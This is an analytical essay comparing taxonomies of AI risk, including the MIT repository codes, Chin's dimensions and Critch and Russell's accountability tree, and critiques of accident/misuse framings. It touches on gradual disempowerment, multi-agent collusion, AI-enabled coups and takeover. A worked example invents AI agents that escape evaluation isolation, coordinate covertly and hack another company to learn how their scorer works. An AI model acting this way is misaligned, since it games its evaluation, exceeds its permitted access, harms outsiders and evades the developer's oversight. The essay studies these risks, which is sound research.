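Slattery and colleagues based their classification of the causes of risk in their repository on Yampolskiy's taxonomy, because it was simple, comprehensive, adequately defined and widely cited. They revised it as they applied it to real entries. Coders found "cause" too broad, since it seemed to include intent and timing, so the team replaced it with "actor". A reviewer objected that "actor" blurred the distinction between AI agents and AI tools (people use guns to kill, but guns are not actors), so the team changed it to "entity". The final version classifies risks by entity (a human or an AI system), intent and timing. An outcome counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

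To find risks to classify, the team searched academic databases and preprint collections, followed up citations and consulted experts. This produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices and moved likely candidates to the front. Forty-three documents qualified, and later recommendations from experts brought the total to 74. The team left out frameworks that weren't in English or that covered only one sector or one type of risk.

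The 1,725 entries that the team copied from these documents overlap, because many documents list the same dangers. Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 entries (86 per cent) by cause. Another 136 gave too little information, and the team discarded 87 that did not describe a risk, such as one that named regulation without explaining how it could do harm.

AI systems were the cause in 42 per cent of the coded entries and humans in 38 per cent. Intentional and unintentional outcomes each made up 35 per cent. Most risks (62 per cent) occurred after deployment, and 13 per cent occurred before it. The most common combination was a human causing harm intentionally after deployment (18 per cent), followed by an AI system causing it unintentionally after deployment (14 per cent).

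The rest of the answers were "other". For the entity question, their share is 21 per cent in the main text and 20 per cent in a supplementary table. This group includes both risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI systems and risks whose cause was unclear in the original source, so the figure cannot show how common interaction is. The published shares for the eight combinations without an "other" add up to only about half of the coded entries. A further 8 per cent are "other" on all three questions, so coding them revealed almost nothing about their causes.

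#### What the codes measure

Slattery and colleagues report no figures for agreement between coders on these answers. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. They do report agreement on which documents to include, but this doesn't measure how reliable the codes are. Two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in a trial (91 per cent) and on all of the 10 per cent of full texts that both read. The team acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way.

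The coders also followed the original wording and avoided guessing what it was meant to say. This makes the coding more faithful to the documents, but phrasing can change the code. The team's early examples include an AI system that someone deliberately designs to be biased, one that becomes biased by accident because of incomplete data, and one that "may have unfair bias". All three could describe the same recruitment program, but the first is coded as intentional, the second as unintentional, and the third would now be coded as "other".

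For this reason, the nearly equal split between humans and AI systems mainly reflects how people write about risk. An author who writes "the model discriminates against women" names the AI system as the cause, while one who writes "the developers used bad data" names humans. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. That advice is sound only if the codes match real causes, and for discrimination they may reflect only the grammatical subject an author chose.

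#### One word for different risks

Researchers use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk, which psychologists call jingle and jangle fallacies. This was one reason for building the repository. Its codes help to separate two meanings of "privacy", leaks of training data and government surveillance. Among entries about obtaining, leaking or inferring sensitive information, 60 per cent were coded as caused by an AI system and 55 per cent as unintentional. Surveillance is grouped with disinformation and influence at scale, where 72 per cent of entries were coded as caused by humans and 89 per cent as intentional. Two officials who both say they want to "protect privacy" could use these codes to see that they are worried about different things.

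Shared labels have to be kept consistent, however. In the published paper, sub-domain 4.2 covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 covers fraud. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* swaps the two numbers. An auditor who writes only "we have addressed 4.2" could therefore mean either sub-domain.

These numbers come from the repository's domain taxonomy, which has 24 sub-domains. The team used it to code 87 per cent of entries. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models and added a domain for the safety and failures of AI systems, because many entries did not fit the existing domains. The new domain was the most widely covered, appearing in 78 per cent of documents.

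A typical framework covers 8 of the 24 sub-domains, and none covers more than 20. Only five documents (7 per cent) cover risks from several AI systems interacting (multi-agent risks), and only two (3 per cent) cover the welfare of AI systems. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so we cannot tell from these figures whether writers were wrong to neglect these subjects. Entry counts cannot stand in for likelihood or severity, because a few documents that divide a subject finely can produce as many entries as a large number that mention it briefly. Multi-agent risks and the loss of human autonomy each make up about 3 per cent of entries, but 7 per cent of documents cover the former and 34 per cent the latter.

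### Chin's seven dimensions

Case A and Case D get the same code on the three causal questions because in both, humans cause harm intentionally after deployment. The repository's domains separate them, since one is a massacre involving weapons and the other is a coup involving the concentration of power. Chin instead asks more questions about how harm comes about, using seven dimensions that he applies to six types of catastrophic risk. He borrows the idea of combining categories with dimensions from fields such as psychiatric diagnosis.

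The table gives his codes for three of the six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, sudden loss of control, and gradual loss of control.

| Dimension | What it distinguishes | CBRN weapons | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional harm | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Harm because AI succeeds at something or because it fails | Competent | Competent | Variable in the text, competent in the summary table |
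| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting | Single-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | A direct causal path, or one with feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved, or also to third parties | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | First-order | Variable in the text, first-order in the summary table |

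Six dimensions have two possible answers and one has three, which gives 192 combinations. That count leaves out "variable", the label Chin uses when a dimension is not specifically relevant to a risk. Checking 192 combinations for missing risks is harder than checking eight. Chin mainly uses the dimensions to describe known risks and to find safety measures that suit each answer.

The sudden and gradual versions of loss of control have little in common, as their codes show. In the sudden version, one highly capable AI system makes and carries out a plan that ends in catastrophe. In the gradual version, many people and AI systems contribute, nobody intends the result, and small disruptions weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Chin compares the sudden version to the 1973 military coup in Chile, and the gradual version to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs helped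 erase almost a trillion dollars from the US stock market in under half an hour. The crash was quick, but firms had spent years making the market depend on such programs.

Chin's text and summary table classify gradual loss of control differently on competency and order. If the text is right, the sudden and gradual versions match only on the dimension of reach. The text is more convincing, at least on order, because in Chin's scenario AI takes over people's jobs, and they then lose their income and autonomy. This resembles his own example of a second-order risk, in which AI causes mass unemployment and political instability follows. On competency, the scenario depends on AI doing the jobs well, but systems that do them badly could also weaken a society.

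#### Doubts about reach

Chin's answers on reach are the hardest to accept. He defines internalised risks as those that mostly affect people or organisations directly involved in the activity, and externalised risks as those that affect third parties, as when pollution harms people who never bought the product. By these definitions, the risk from CBRN weapons should count as externalised. If the group in Case A releases a contagious pathogen, nearly all the victims will have had no part in making the weapon or the model. Radioactive fallout also drifts over people nobody targeted.

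Counting the target of an attack as directly involved in it might justify the code for a poisoning with one intended victim, but not for a pandemic. It is an even weaker justification for sudden loss of control, which Chin also calls internalised although the example he models ends in human extinction. Everyone would have to count as directly involved, including people who had never used a computer, and then no harm to humans could ever be external.

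The mistake matters because Chin bases his choice of safety measures on these classifications. For externalised risks, he recommends impact assessments, system-wide analysis of effects, and rules that change people's incentives. For internalised risks, he adds nothing to the measures he recommends under the other dimensions. Anyone who followed the table would therefore consider effects on outsiders when building a data centre, whose environmental harm Chin codes as externalised, but not when assessing a model that could help start an epidemic.

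His geopolitical category shows another limit, which is that two risks can be coded the same way and still need different remedies. Chin has in mind tensions that arise because countries are racing to develop AI, and he codes the risk as non-linear, externalised and second-order. That coding fits Case E quite well, but its danger comes from using AI to find missiles and would remain if nobody were racing. Chin says the six risks and seven dimensions are not exhaustive, and he adds step-by-step pathways partly so that people can find measures for specific scenarios.

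### Accountability as a decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, chose accountability as their basis and arranged their questions in a fixed order. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who start with a failure that they want to avoid and divide its possible causes again and again. If the branches cover every possibility at each point, the final categories must cover every possibility too. Critch and Russell apply the tree to harm on the scale of a whole society:

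1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the AI technology? If not, the risk is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. If so, did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. If they did, did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. If they did, did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
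5. If they did, were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

These five yes-or-no questions would give 32 combinations if they were treated as independent axes. The tree has only six end points because every "no" ends the process. That makes it easy to use but discards information. For example, once a coder decides that no single group is accountable, the tree has no place to record whether some of the companies involved foresaw the harm and carried on.

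Critch and Russell think a taxonomy of AI risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They point out that covering every possibility is not enough. For example, dividing risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every risk without helping anyone understand them.

Type 1 best supports their claim to have met this standard. They criticise Yampolskiy for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention, when several systems with different creators may cause harm together. In their main example, a story about a "production web", competing firms sell software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that managers let it run their companies. Firms that keep human staff cannot match the automated companies' prices. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to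 supply one another until they need nothing from people. By the time these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily.

No one in the story builds the production web or wants it to exist, so looking for a culprit would be a waste of time. Critch and Russell instead recommend rules for the collective behavior of many agents. They compare this with food regulation, in which a regulator can test the whole food supply for traces of lead that a person could not notice in one meal.

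The tree works less well when the people who create an AI system are not the people who misuse it. In Case A, a company builds the model and a different group uses it to make a weapon. The fourth question is about the creators' intentions, so a literal answer leads away from criminal weaponisation and towards Type 3 or Type 4. A coder could count the group as a creator because it repurposed the model, but then "creator" includes some users. Case B raises another problem because none of the questions is about what the AI system was trying to do. An agent that schemes and a bridge-design program with a bug could both be "worse than expected".

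The following table applies the three causal questions and the tree to the five cases.

| Case | Entity, intent and timing | Type in the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| A: pathogen attack | Human, intentional, after deployment | 5 if the group counts as a creator, otherwise probably 3 or 4 |
| B: deceptive agent | AI; intentional for the agent but not for the company; timing depends on when the agent goes into use | 3, or 4 if the company expected a substantial risk |
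| C: decisions handed over | Human or other, unintentional, after deployment | 1, unless a single company created all the systems |
| D: takeover with obedient AI | Human, intentional, after deployment | 5, or 6 if the group acts for a state |
| E: nuclear crisis | Human or other, unintentional if neither side wants war, after deployment | 6 if the rival meant the tool for an attack, otherwise probably 4 |

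Cases C and E can get the same causal code, as Cases A and D do. The tree usually separates them, but using it requires knowing what people expected and intended, which may be hard to establish even after an investigation.

### A worked example: agents that break out of an evaluation

Another invented case shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose a developer is evaluating the cyber capabilities of many AI agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them work together to break into another company's computers to find out how the program that scores the evaluation works. The developer takes a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

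The entity question is the easiest to answer. AI agents took the actions, so the answer is "AI", although the developer ran the evaluation and the isolation failed. A coder would have reason to answer "human" if someone described the incident as "a developer failed to contain its agents".

Whether an outcome counts as intentional depends on whose intent is meant. The developer did not want its agents to attack another company, but the agents broke in to learn about the scorer, so the attack was an expected result of pursuing their goal. Slattery and colleagues define intent in terms of an entity pursuing a goal, which suggests that the agents' goal should count if they are the entity. But their database shows that the difficulty is general. Among entries about AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, 52 per cent are labelled "intentional", 14 per cent "unintentional" and 34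 per cent "other".

Timing depends on what counts as deployment. Slattery and colleagues found no definition in Yampolskiy's paper, so they took the word to mean that end users, not just developers, are using a product. An internal evaluation happens before deployment under that definition. However, people care about deployment largely because that is when a system can start to affect outsiders, and these agents are already affecting another company's computers. By that standard, they are deployed as soon as they can reach those computers, even during an internal evaluation.

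Four codes are possible when the entity is "AI". The table shows how many of the repository's coded entries have each one.

| | Intentional (the agents' goal) | Unintentional (the developer's goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment (no end users yet) | Under 2% | 2% |
| After deployment (the agents can affect outsiders) | 5% | 14% |

The break-in is therefore either a kind of risk that frameworks hardly mention or one of their most common concerns, depending only on the definitions used. Slattery and colleagues warn that concentrating on risks after deployment may hide threats from development itself, and under their definition of deployment, the break-in is such a threat. A company that treated testing as the safe stage because no customers were involved would overlook it.

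Classifying the break-in by domain is just as awkward. Cyberattacks belong under malicious actors and misuse, but no malicious human directs this one. The break-in also fits the sub-domain for AI systems with conflicting goals and the one for multi-agent risks, which covers agents cooperating to get around safeguards. The repository's coders put each risk in the single most relevant category. If they chose multi-agent risks, someone searching only for cyberattacks would miss the case.

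Chin's dimensions highlight other features of the case: the agents are competent, there are hundreds of them, and the harm reaches a company outside the evaluation. He classifies both cyber offence and sudden loss of control as single-agent and internalised, so the case matches neither. This does not refute him, because the case is invented and he was describing typical catastrophes. But anyone preparing only for the typical version would have little reason to watch how agents communicate.

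In Critch and Russell's tree, the case is too small to count, because a break-in at one company does not harm a whole society. A larger attack of the same kind would probably be Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what the developer had expected. Type 4 is unfortunately named "wilful indifference". Developers test for dangerous abilities because they think there may be a risk, so a developer whose precautions fail could be put in the same category as one who took none.

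The codes show what needs fixing more directly than the label "loss of control" does. Stronger isolation during evaluations and monitoring of messages between agents might help, but identity checks on customers would not, because there are no customers. A safety team could also use the codes to search for earlier incidents with the same features, even if the people who reported them never used that term.

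The phrase does draw attention to whether people could stop the agents, which none of these schemes records. In this case the developer could not try to stop them for a week, because it did not know that they were responsible. An incident that developers halt within a minute and one that they discover a week later could get identical answers on entity, intent, timing and all seven of Chin's dimensions. A classifier could add a question about how quickly people regained control, with "never" as one of the answers. Loss of control would then be an axis on which incidents differ by degree, instead of a yes-or-no category. The codes also leave out the order of events, which a threat model would include. The agents' isolation breaks down before so many of them can join the attack.

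## Risks that a single concept leaves out

The neglect argument against a single concept is that the concept determines what counts as a threat, that researchers do not study what it excludes, and that some of what it excludes is grave. If all this is true, a concept could perfectly describe the threats it covers and still make people less safe.

Every concept with a boundary excludes something, and that is harmless by itself. The definition of cancer excludes heart disease, and hospitals treat both. Exclusion does damage only when people mistake the concept for a complete account of the danger, or when funders and regulators use the concept to decide what to work on.

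The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about research, which is empirical and hard to test. If few people study a risk that a popular concept excludes, the concept may be the reason, but the risk may also be hard to study, belong to another discipline or look unlikely. Experiments have found that people underrate causes missing from a list, but those experiments did not measure what researchers choose to study. Whether the omitted risks are serious is a separate question, and the answer differs from risk to risk.

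### Accidents, misuse and structure

The best-documented dispute about omitted risks concerns a pair of categories rather than a single concept. By 2019, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this division misses structural risk, which comes from the incentives people face and the environment in which they make decisions.

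Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories, misuse and accidents, draw attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then choose remedies aimed at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. Their example is the railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a war. Historians still debate how much this mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as intended and without anyone misusing them.

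One way to tell whether structure matters is to imagine that a single person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, "accident" describes it well enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, looking at the incentives is more useful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of asking what set the avalanche off. In Case E, which closely follows one of their examples, a calmer commander might help in one crisis, but the missiles would be just as easy to find in the next.

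What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

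Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article only partly supports the neglect argument. They acknowledge that analysts of nuclear strategy had already described the danger in Case E, so the division into accidents and misuse had not stopped those specialists from studying it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI policy initiatives would consider too few problems and solutions, partly because the initiatives involved few historians and social scientists. The dispute also shows that the neglect argument applies to lists as well as to single concepts, because people who assume that two categories are exhaustive can overlook a third.

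### Krueger's objection and the replies to it

Krueger (2023) took the criticism further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" wrongly suggests that someone wanted the disaster, while "accident" excuses developers who should have known better by suggesting that nobody could have predicted it.

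Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To Shah, "structural" is the term that sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often described reality better. He worried that blaming developers would lead people to think that developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

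Other replies defended the division itself. Steven Byrnes wanted to be able to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. He wrote that newcomers often assume he means the second, even after he has corrected them many times. Rob Bensinger thought the terms might be poor but the concepts were natural, since developers either intended the bad outcome or did not. If a would-be dictator loses control of his AI system, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the man's plans no longer affect the outcome. Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that developers sought an outcome or only that they could predict it. In his view, a known side effect is not an accident.

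Some of this disagreement is about the word "accident". Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, wrote that road safety specialists are moving away from it because it sounds like an excuse. Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger's question about foresight matters more. A company that expects a 5 per cent chance of disaster and carries on does not want the disaster, but it can hardly call it unforeseen. This case falls under wilful indifference in Critch and Russell's decision tree, but it fits neither category in a simple choice between accident and misuse.

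In the discussion of *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Byrnes imagined a war in which both sides use AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire. This fits neither "accident" nor "misuse", because the systems do what their designers intended and he would not necessarily call either side a bad actor. Classifying cases by whether the system did what its designers intended would cover all of them.

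Krueger's claim that most existential risk is structural also has a problem, because it requires structural risk to be a class with a boundary. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective that should complement the accident and misuse perspectives, and they applied it to a car crash that was also an accident. If structure is a way of examining any risk, it makes little sense to ask what share of the total is structural. Krueger could say instead that changing developers' incentives would reduce existential risk more than changing their skills or intentions would. Researchers could investigate that claim, and it is compatible with what Byrnes and Bensinger say, because one can ask both whether anyone intended a harm and what incentives led to it.

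### Disempowerment without an AI that seeks power

Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of a catastrophe that involves neither a malicious actor nor a malfunction. The paper first explains why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it, so companies depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order.

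AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work better or more cheaply. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that do not, as in Critch and Russell's production web. People who lose their wages also lose their influence as consumers. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, just as governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. The process can start before the technology is ready. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and employers then have more reason to automate it.

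Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to protect people from a failing one may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

A concept based on power-seeking excludes Case C because such a concept requires an AI system with a hostile or flawed goal. Every system in Case C may be doing what its operators asked, in which case inspectors looking for hidden goals would find none. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

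The severity of this danger is disputed. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it. This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that people who resisted would lose out to people who did not. Their answer shows that resistance would be hard but doesn't establish that it would fail. Jedlička still sees danger, because he expects that conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

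### Catastrophe by accumulation

Thinking of a catastrophe as a sudden event leaves out other risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, not for a combination of events that is bad in sum. The risks she calls accumulative are combinations of this kind.

She illustrates them with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated disinformation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have worn down people's trust in institutions and in each other. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A society in better condition might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

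The cyberattack is as sudden as anything in a takeover story, so the two types of risk differ in more than speed. A single superintelligent system explains the collapse in a decisive catastrophe, but the final blow in an accumulative one explains little without the years of damage before it. Most of that damage already appears in standard lists of AI risks, under headings such as disinformation and cyberattack. Someone who studied each item on such a list separately could still miss the danger they pose together.

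In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a polycrisis as several harms that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. If disinformation alone would cause 10 units of harm and cyberattacks alone 20, but together they cause 60, half of the damage comes from their interaction. Bales suggests this can happen when one harm weakens society's ability to deal with another. A government busy with constant cyberattacks has fewer experts and less money for an epidemic. If inequality also grows, rich people can use private hospitals and have less reason to care that the public ones are failing.

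The claim that such a collapse would be permanent is the hardest part to defend. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example, the Covid-19 pandemic, shows how quickly a disruption can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that they could not recover from something worse. Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI might reduce the same harms.

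### Failures among several agents

Research on misaligned AI often concerns one system and the people who are supposed to control it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail:

- In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Two self-driving cars that meet on a narrow road may both be trying to avoid a crash, but they will collide if one swerves to its left and the other to its right.
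- In conflict, agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. Two military systems might each serve their own government faithfully and still fight a war that leaves both countries worse off.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete, as when the pricing systems of rival shops keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. One is emergent agency, in which harmless systems combine into a group with abilities or goals that no member has. A laboratory could test every member separately, find nothing wrong and approve a dangerous group.

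The focus on a single agent excludes these risks. This focus comes more from habit than from definition. Carlsmith's concept allows for many AI systems that seek power, together or separately, but developers usually test their systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Even a wider reading of Carlsmith would not cover every multi-agent failure, because the two cars collide without either one seeking power.

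### Seizure of power with obedient AI

Case D is the clearest example of a danger that grows as AI systems become more obedient. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. According to its summary, even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, but AI could replace them. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

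Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. AI systems that replace officials or soldiers could be loyal only to the head of the institution. They could also have secret loyalties, so that a military system appears to serve the state but serves an executive at the company that built it. Finally, a few people could have access to abilities that nobody else can match, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development.

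Loss-of-control concepts usually exclude coups in which a person uses AI to seize power, because they only cover outcomes where an AI ends up in charge. An AI that is secretly loyal to one person is a partial exception. It deceives almost everyone who uses it, so tests for hidden goals might reveal the loyalty even though a human put it there. An AI that is openly loyal to one person would pass the same tests because its loyalty isn't hidden.

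Coups and AI takeovers may also make each other more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems with the attempt and could not easily use other people to control those systems. Bales similarly argues that if a society has already concentrated power or handed most decisions to AI, an AI system would need less ability to take over and could find the attempt worthwhile even if it were less intent on power. Even someone who cares only about AI takeover therefore has a reason to study some of the risks that a power-seeking concept leaves out.

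### Whether definitions caused the neglect

Several writers agree that researchers have given these risks less attention. Bales calls the power-seeking threat model relatively well explored and other paths to catastrophe comparatively neglected in the academic literature. Kulveit and colleagues say deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Multi-agent risks are also rare in the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected. But this does not show that a definition caused the unequal attention.

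Hammond and colleagues give practical reasons why multi-agent risks have received less attention. Advanced multi-agent systems were rare, or people used them only in controlled places such as automated warehouses, and researchers had not solved the simpler problem of making a single system safe. The power-seeking model may also be well explored partly because people have been thinking about something like it for so long. Kasirzadeh traces fears of machines taking over back to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Alan Turing in 1950.

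Ord's definition of catastrophe is the best candidate for a definition that leaves out risks, since it explicitly rules out accumulative catastrophes. But Kasirzadeh also quotes Ord describing climate change as a gradual, continuous process that results from the choices of everyone in the world. Ord's definition did not stop him from thinking about gradual dangers. At most, it may have discouraged him or his readers from looking for them in AI.

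The people who pointed out these omissions were often close to AI safety research. Krueger contributed to *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues. This suggests that some people who worked with the usual concepts still noticed what they left out, although the overlap may also mean that few people were working on the gaps. Research has grown since then, at least on multi-agent risks. *Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for auditing collusion among AI agents and cites several other studies on the subject.

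The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the neglect argument, in which a narrow concept delays work on the risks it excludes. To show that the concept caused the delay, someone would have to compare research before and after people adopted it, or find good proposals that funders rejected because they fell outside it. Without such evidence, the practical explanations for the delay are at least as convincing.

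### Widening the concept

A defender of a single concept can respond to each omission by dropping the feature of the concept that caused it. The table shows what each change would involve and what people would lose.

| Omitted risk | Feature that excludes it | How to include it | What the wider concept no longer indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | A hostile or flawed goal | Count any lasting loss of human influence | Whether to look for the cause inside an AI system |
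| Accumulative risk | A sudden event | Count the slow damage before the event | When the catastrophe starts |
| Multi-agent failure | A single agent | Count groups, even if no member is at fault | Which system to test or correct |
| AI-enabled coup | An AI in charge | Count control by too few people | Whether more obedient systems are safer |

Some writers already use "loss of control" in this wider sense. Kulveit and colleagues write of a "gradual loss of control of our own civilization", and Bales calls a similar outcome "systemic control loss". A defender of the single concept can reasonably say that such dangers belong under loss of control, since people in these scenarios lose the ability to direct what happens to them.

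But a concept that covers more is usually less precise, as Sartori warned, and here the lost precision has practical consequences. A company that fears losing control of an agent can test whether its staff are able to interrupt and correct it. The ministry in Case C would pass that test, because it can switch its systems off whenever it likes, but it has nobody left who can do the work. For this kind of loss, Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measurements, such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Nobody could learn anything about the deceptive agent in Case B from those figures. An official who reads that a company has "addressed loss of control" cannot tell which of the two problems it has worked on.

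A wider concept can also lead people to treat an argument or evidence for one danger as support for another, because both have the same name. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that some AI systems will seek power, but not that ministries will replace their staff with AI. Likewise, evidence that competition leads companies to automate is not evidence that AI agents will be deceptive.

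Adding adjectives to a single concept reduces these problems. "Sudden loss of control" and "gradual loss of control" are clear enough if people always use the full phrases, but then they are relying mostly on the narrower terms. Kasirzadeh also keeps narrower categories within her unifying framework. She argues that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps between them, and she offers the accumulative view to unify them. But she still recommends centralised controls for decisive risks and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for accumulative ones. Her framework unifies risks by showing how they affect each other, which does not require a definition that covers them all.

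### Leaving some risks to other fields

A defender of a single concept can also accept that it leaves out some risks and deny that this is a fault. No field has to study every danger, and researchers who understand deceptive AI agents may have little to contribute on nuclear submarines. This is a good answer if the question is only about misaligned AI, but not if it is about AI risk as a whole.

Even for a narrow concept, the answer works only if another field studies the omitted risk. Nuclear strategists have done so for Case E, but Case C is less likely to be studied. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe found that social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI, with some exceptions, especially in economics. Kulveit and colleagues think that understanding gradual disempowerment will require economics, political science, sociology and several other disciplines. Each could study its own part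 and assume that another was studying the whole. In 2026, Jedlička still complained that writers on gradual scenarios drew only superficially on the social sciences.

Studying some of the omitted risks also requires skills that only AI researchers have. A historian of coups may know how plotters win over an army but cannot inspect a military AI system for a secret loyalty. Hammond and colleagues hope to learn from financial regulation, where regulators already deal with many interacting systems. But those regulators cannot discover how two companies' newest agents will behave together unless the companies let someone test them together. A research group that specialises in power-seeking could reasonably leave nuclear stability to the strategists, provided it checks that some of them are working on AI, but it would have more trouble finding others to study secret loyalties.

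## How the list of categories changes estimates of risk

Even if other fields study the risks that a concept leaves out, governments and funders still need to know how likely each risk is. They have no record of AI catastrophes to count, so they have to ask people for estimates, which depend partly on the list of possibilities those people see. Psychologists have found that when a list omits some causes, people give too little probability to "all other causes" (pruning bias). They have also found that estimates shift with the number of categories on the list (partition dependence).

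### Why a car won't start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) demonstrated pruning bias with a question about cars. A fault tree divides a failure into its possible causes, much as Critch and Russell's decision tree does. Engineers rely on fault trees for technologies like nuclear power, which have had too few accidents for engineers to use statistics.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment in detail. Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch of a tree of possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees with only three of the named branches. Their instructions warned them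 that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

When branches are removed from a tree, "all other problems" includes whatever they covered. Students who saw the full tree assigned 19.5 per cent to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems". A group whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have assigned the total, 46.8 per cent, to "all other problems", but it assigned only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

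| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

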